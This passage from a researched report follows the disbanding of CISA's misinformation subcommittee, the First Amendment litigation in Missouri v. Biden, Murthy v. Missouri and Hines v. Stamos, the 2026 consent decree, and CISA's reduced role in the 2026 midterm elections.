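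Their article appeared in March 2023, about two weeks after Taibbi and another journalist, Michael Shellenberger, testified to Congress about a "Censorship Industrial Complex." It said that CISA had disbanded the group that week, but the decision was more than three months old by then, so the testimony cannot have caused it. The article also reported CISA's explanation that Easterly had made the decision late the previous year. The mistake is understandable, because the minutes seem to have appeared on the agency's website only around late February.

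Earlier criticism could still have influenced her. There had been the uproar over the board, and in October 2022 The Intercept published a text message in which Easterly said she wanted the government to work with platforms to understand false claims so that agencies could answer them. At an advisory committee meeting in September, according to CISA, Ted Schlein wanted to drop the words "mis- and dis-information" because they had become politicized, and to talk instead about giving Americans accurate information. Easterly told the meeting that the agency was committed to remaining nonpartisan.

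On the other hand, she also ended the subcommittee on strategic communications, whose work included the redesign of CISA's website and had attracted no comparable controversy. She gave the remaining groups new priorities for 2023, so the change was part of a wider reorganization. The official explanation is plausible, but it does not explain why she gave the misinformation subcommittee no new questions when its members had expected to do more. Political pressure is a reasonable guess, though no published document shows that it was her reason.

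Starbird remained on the advisory committee. By June 2023 she had moved to its technical advisory group and had been to one meeting. The group's priorities for the year included working with security researchers and promoting programming methods that prevent a common type of software flaw.

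## What courts and the government decided afterwards

No court has decided whether the subcommittee's advice was lawful. The main lawsuit over federal contact with social media companies concerned what officials told them, and the Trump administration settled it in March 2026. A separate suit against Starbird and other researchers failed that July. The administration also cut much of CISA's help for election offices, including security services unrelated to false information.

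### Persuasion and coercion

Officials may express their own views and try to persuade others, but the First Amendment forbids them to threaten a private company into suppressing someone else's speech. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* in 1963, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices about titles it considered objectionable, told them that the police had lists of these titles, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police then checked whether the distributors had complied. The commission had not banned anything itself, but the Court called its notices a "system of informal censorship."

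In May 2024, the Supreme Court distinguished government persuasion from coercion in *NRA v. Vullo*. The justices said Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York, was free to criticize the National Rifle Association forcefully in the hope that others would follow her lead. But the NRA alleged that she had also told an insurer it could avoid liability for unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, was coercion.

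Many courts weigh the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Supreme Court called these factors helpful but did not make them a fixed test. Lower courts in the social media case also asked whether officials had "significantly encouraged" a company's decision. That question mattered for CISA because it relies largely on companies' cooperation.

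### CISA in the lower courts

The attorneys general of Missouri and Louisiana filed *Missouri v. Biden* in May 2022, while the subcommittee was still writing its first report. Five individuals, including three doctors and the publisher of a news website, joined the two states, according to *The Supreme Court rules on the government pressuring websites to moderate content* (Bomboy, 2024). The plaintiffs accused federal officials of pressing the platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19, Hunter Biden's laptop and the 2020 election.

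On July 4, 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, found that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He issued a preliminary injunction that barred CISA and other agencies from urging platforms to remove protected speech while the case continued. The order also restricted government contact with the Election Integrity Partnership. Doughty wrote that, if the allegations were true, the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history."

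On September 8, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, made the injunction much narrower and left CISA out of it. On October 3, the panel extended the injunction to CISA and six of the agency's officials and employees, according to a U.S. government filing to the Supreme Court (2023). Techdirt's *5th Circuit Continues To 5th Circuit* (2023), a critical commentary, used software to compare the two opinions and found that they differed only on CISA. The judges heard no new oral argument between the two opinions.

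The appeals court's revised opinion treated switchboarding as more than passing on messages. The Blaze's *Federal appeals court further curbs Biden administration's ability to police and censor* reports that the judges found CISA had pushed platforms to adopt stricter policies on election speech and had told them whether the posts it forwarded were true or false. When the platforms removed those posts, the judges wrote, "they did not do so independently." The Washington Examiner's *Court bans cybersecurity agency contact with social media platforms* summarized this as significant encouragement. It is the most serious judicial finding against CISA in this dispute, but it is based on the agency's own dealings with companies, not the subcommittee's recommendations.

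### The Supreme Court's ruling on standing

The Supreme Court put the injunction on hold in October 2023 and reversed it 6–3 on June 26, 2024, in a case by then called *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority held that none of the plaintiffs had standing, because none had shown an injury that the defendants caused and that a court could remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote the opinion, and Howe describes her reasoning in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*.

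The plaintiffs wanted an order limiting the government's future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to a government defendant's actions. Barrett thought past restrictions were weak evidence of that risk. The platforms had moderated similar content long before the officials became involved, and they could keep enforcing their own rules even if a court ruled against the government.

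Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against COVID-19 vaccine and mask mandates, came closest to showing that she could sue. Facebook had restricted her account, but it had begun acting against her pages before nearly all of its communications with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By the time she joined the case in August 2022, the officials' messages about COVID-19 had "slowed to a trickle." Barrett also rejected the argument that the plaintiffs could sue because they had lost the chance to read other people's posts, since accepting it would allow almost any social media user to sue.

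The majority did not decide whether any official's conduct amounted to coercion, and it did not approve or condemn switchboarding. Barrett called some of Doughty's factual findings "clearly erroneous." The ruling left the Fifth Circuit's finding against CISA without legal force.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have decided the question. He argued that senior officials had "continuously harried and implicitly threatened Facebook" over COVID-19 posts in 2021 and 2022, that the company had repeatedly given in, and that Hines had shown past injury and a threat of more. He warned that the majority was leaving future officials "an attractive model" for controlling what people say. His coercion argument was about the White House and Facebook, so it helps much less in judging CISA's work on elections.

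### The settlement of 2026

The justices sent the case back to Doughty, who in November 2024 allowed the plaintiffs to gather more evidence on standing. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026) mistakenly describes the case as having ended in dismissal in 2024.

The federal government, which had been the defendant, then took the plaintiffs' side. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14149, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship." He accused the Biden administration of suppressing speech "under the guise of" fighting misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, and told the attorney general to investigate the previous four years and recommend remedies. That period included the subcommittee's work but not CISA's switchboarding, which took place during Trump's first term.

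Jay Bhattacharya, one of the plaintiffs, withdrew from the suit in April 2025 because he had become director of the National Institutes of Health, one of the defendants. On March 23, 2026, the two sides signed a settlement that became the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*. Doughty approved it, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*.

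For ten years, the decree bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them suppress protected speech. It also bars them from acting to "unilaterally direct or veto" the companies' decisions. But it protects only posts by the three remaining individual plaintiffs and by officials and agencies of the two states acting in their official roles. If an agency violates the decree, the plaintiffs must first complain to it and give it at least 15 business days to respond. After that, the judge can do little more than order the agency to remove or retract what it said.

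Agencies may still say a post is wrong and give companies information to use as they wish. CISA could therefore probably resume switchboarding, even for the plaintiffs' posts, if it made no threats and left the decisions to the companies. The Fifth Circuit's injunction was stricter because it also barred significant encouragement.

Eric Schmitt, who brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general and is now a US senator, overstated what the settlement says. *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from his Senate office, announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored protected speech. The decree quotes Trump's accusation to that effect, but the parties agreed that, except where the text explicitly says so, the decree is not evidence or an admission on any issue of fact or law. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai,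 told The Daily Signal that the Biden administration's "pressure campaign" was among its most egregious acts of corruption. Because the defendants took that view, they had little reason to contest the plaintiffs' account. The Justice Department (2026) settled a related case, *Berenson v. Biden*, by that May.

The decree does not mention Starbird or the subcommittee.

### The private suit against Starbird

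In May 2023, Hines and Jim Hoft, another plaintiff in the government case, sued Starbird, Alex Stamos, his Stanford colleague Renée DiResta and several institutions in *Hines v. Stamos*. They alleged that the researchers had colluded with the federal government to censor Americans. America First Legal, a conservative group associated with Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, represented the plaintiffs. The suit concerned the Election Integrity Partnership and the Virality Project, a smaller study of rumors about COVID-19 vaccines, rather than Starbird's advice to CISA.

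Doughty dismissed the case for lack of standing on July 1, 2026, after the plaintiffs had obtained documents and testimony. DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, quotes him as agreeing that this process had "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for the claim that the researchers had coerced a platform into censoring the plaintiffs. Hines's pages appeared in one ticket, which came from an outside tip and which an analyst had marked as out of scope.

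Hoft had more evidence, since nineteen tickets involved his website, The Gateway Pundit, or its social media accounts, and researchers had sent some of them to platforms. In a passage of the ruling that Masnick (2026) quotes on Techdirt, Doughty wrote that the defendants had sometimes recommended removing Hoft's posts. This contradicts Starbird's belief that analysts had learned to report a violation without asking for removal. It does not show that she made or saw any of those requests, and the tickets did not establish that any platform had acted because of them. In one case, Facebook had labeled the post hours before the researchers reported it.

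DiResta and Masnick both strongly opposed the suit. The judge they quote had ruled for Hines and Hoft in 2023, so the quotations carry more weight than their commentary.

DiResta wrote that "the process is the punishment." By her account, Stanford spent millions of dollars on its defense and closed the Stanford Internet Observatory because of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure, and she lost her job.

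Starbird is still a professor at the University of Washington. Her recent public work is on other subjects. The University of Washington's *Oct. 1* (2026) announced a talk on how Facebook and Instagram posts portray players in the women's professional basketball league, where she once played. Her most specific public position on what government should do is still the one she gave the Daily Caller News Foundation, that officials should report posts to platforms only in a few cases.

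### CISA's retreat from election work

The government had begun to reduce its contact with social media companies before Trump returned to office. After Doughty's 2023 injunction, the FBI stopped meeting with the companies to share information about foreign influence campaigns, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). CISA said it had no contact with the companies on Election Day 2023. The Supreme Court had put the injunction on hold by then, so CISA was more cautious than any court order required.

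CISA still helped election offices on Election Day 2024. It ran a war room to exchange intelligence with state and local officials, updated reporters every few hours and tried to educate the public about foreign disinformation, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In her replies to the subcommittee, Easterly had agreed to give election officials similar help.

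Much of that work ended in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees that January, including the one Starbird had served on. The administration then cut about 1,000 employees from CISA and $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of them for state and local election officials, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026). CISA was largely absent from that year's elections. The National Science Foundation, which had helped pay for the Partnership's work in 2022, canceled grants for research on misinformation.

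Trump's order explains why the administration wanted the government out of disputes over false claims, but not why states lost technical services. Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that before the 2026 midterms CISA no longer offered them live emergency drills or penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private testing instead.

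### The 2026 midterms

In August 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, promised a new election security plan by the middle of the month. At the same time, he threatened election officials who would not cooperate with the administration's methods of searching for noncitizen voters. CISA released the plan on September 24, 40 days before the election. The 13-page plan lists services for election offices and warns of software flaws, hacked voter databases, insiders and bomb threats. It mentions no specific threat in 2026 from Russia, Iran or China.

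Swenson (2026) reported in *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* that Mullin said CISA would carry out the plan "in full." Cisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, replied, "yeah, nice effort." He wanted federal money for cybersecurity so that Nevada's taxpayers would not have to pay for it. Shenna Bellows of Maine had said in August that CISA's communications were "sporadic and irregular" and that she wanted the agency to restore intelligence briefings on foreign adversaries. Three years earlier, Easterly had accepted the subcommittee's advice to pass such intelligence on promptly.

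Aguilar, Bellows and Minnesota's secretary of state are Democrats. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, was more satisfied. He acknowledged the cutbacks but said CISA was still checking his state's public websites for security problems at no charge. His office had also hired an election security adviser who was leaving CISA, something few small counties could do.

Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*. But officials there and elsewhere warned that the staff cuts had damaged working relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources. In 2022, the subcommittee had singled out the offices in those jurisdictions as the least able to find and answer false claims. On November 2, the day before the election, the Times reported that CISA would be "largely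 absent from the action," leaving the federal government less able to help states with problems ranging from broken voting machines to online hoaxes.
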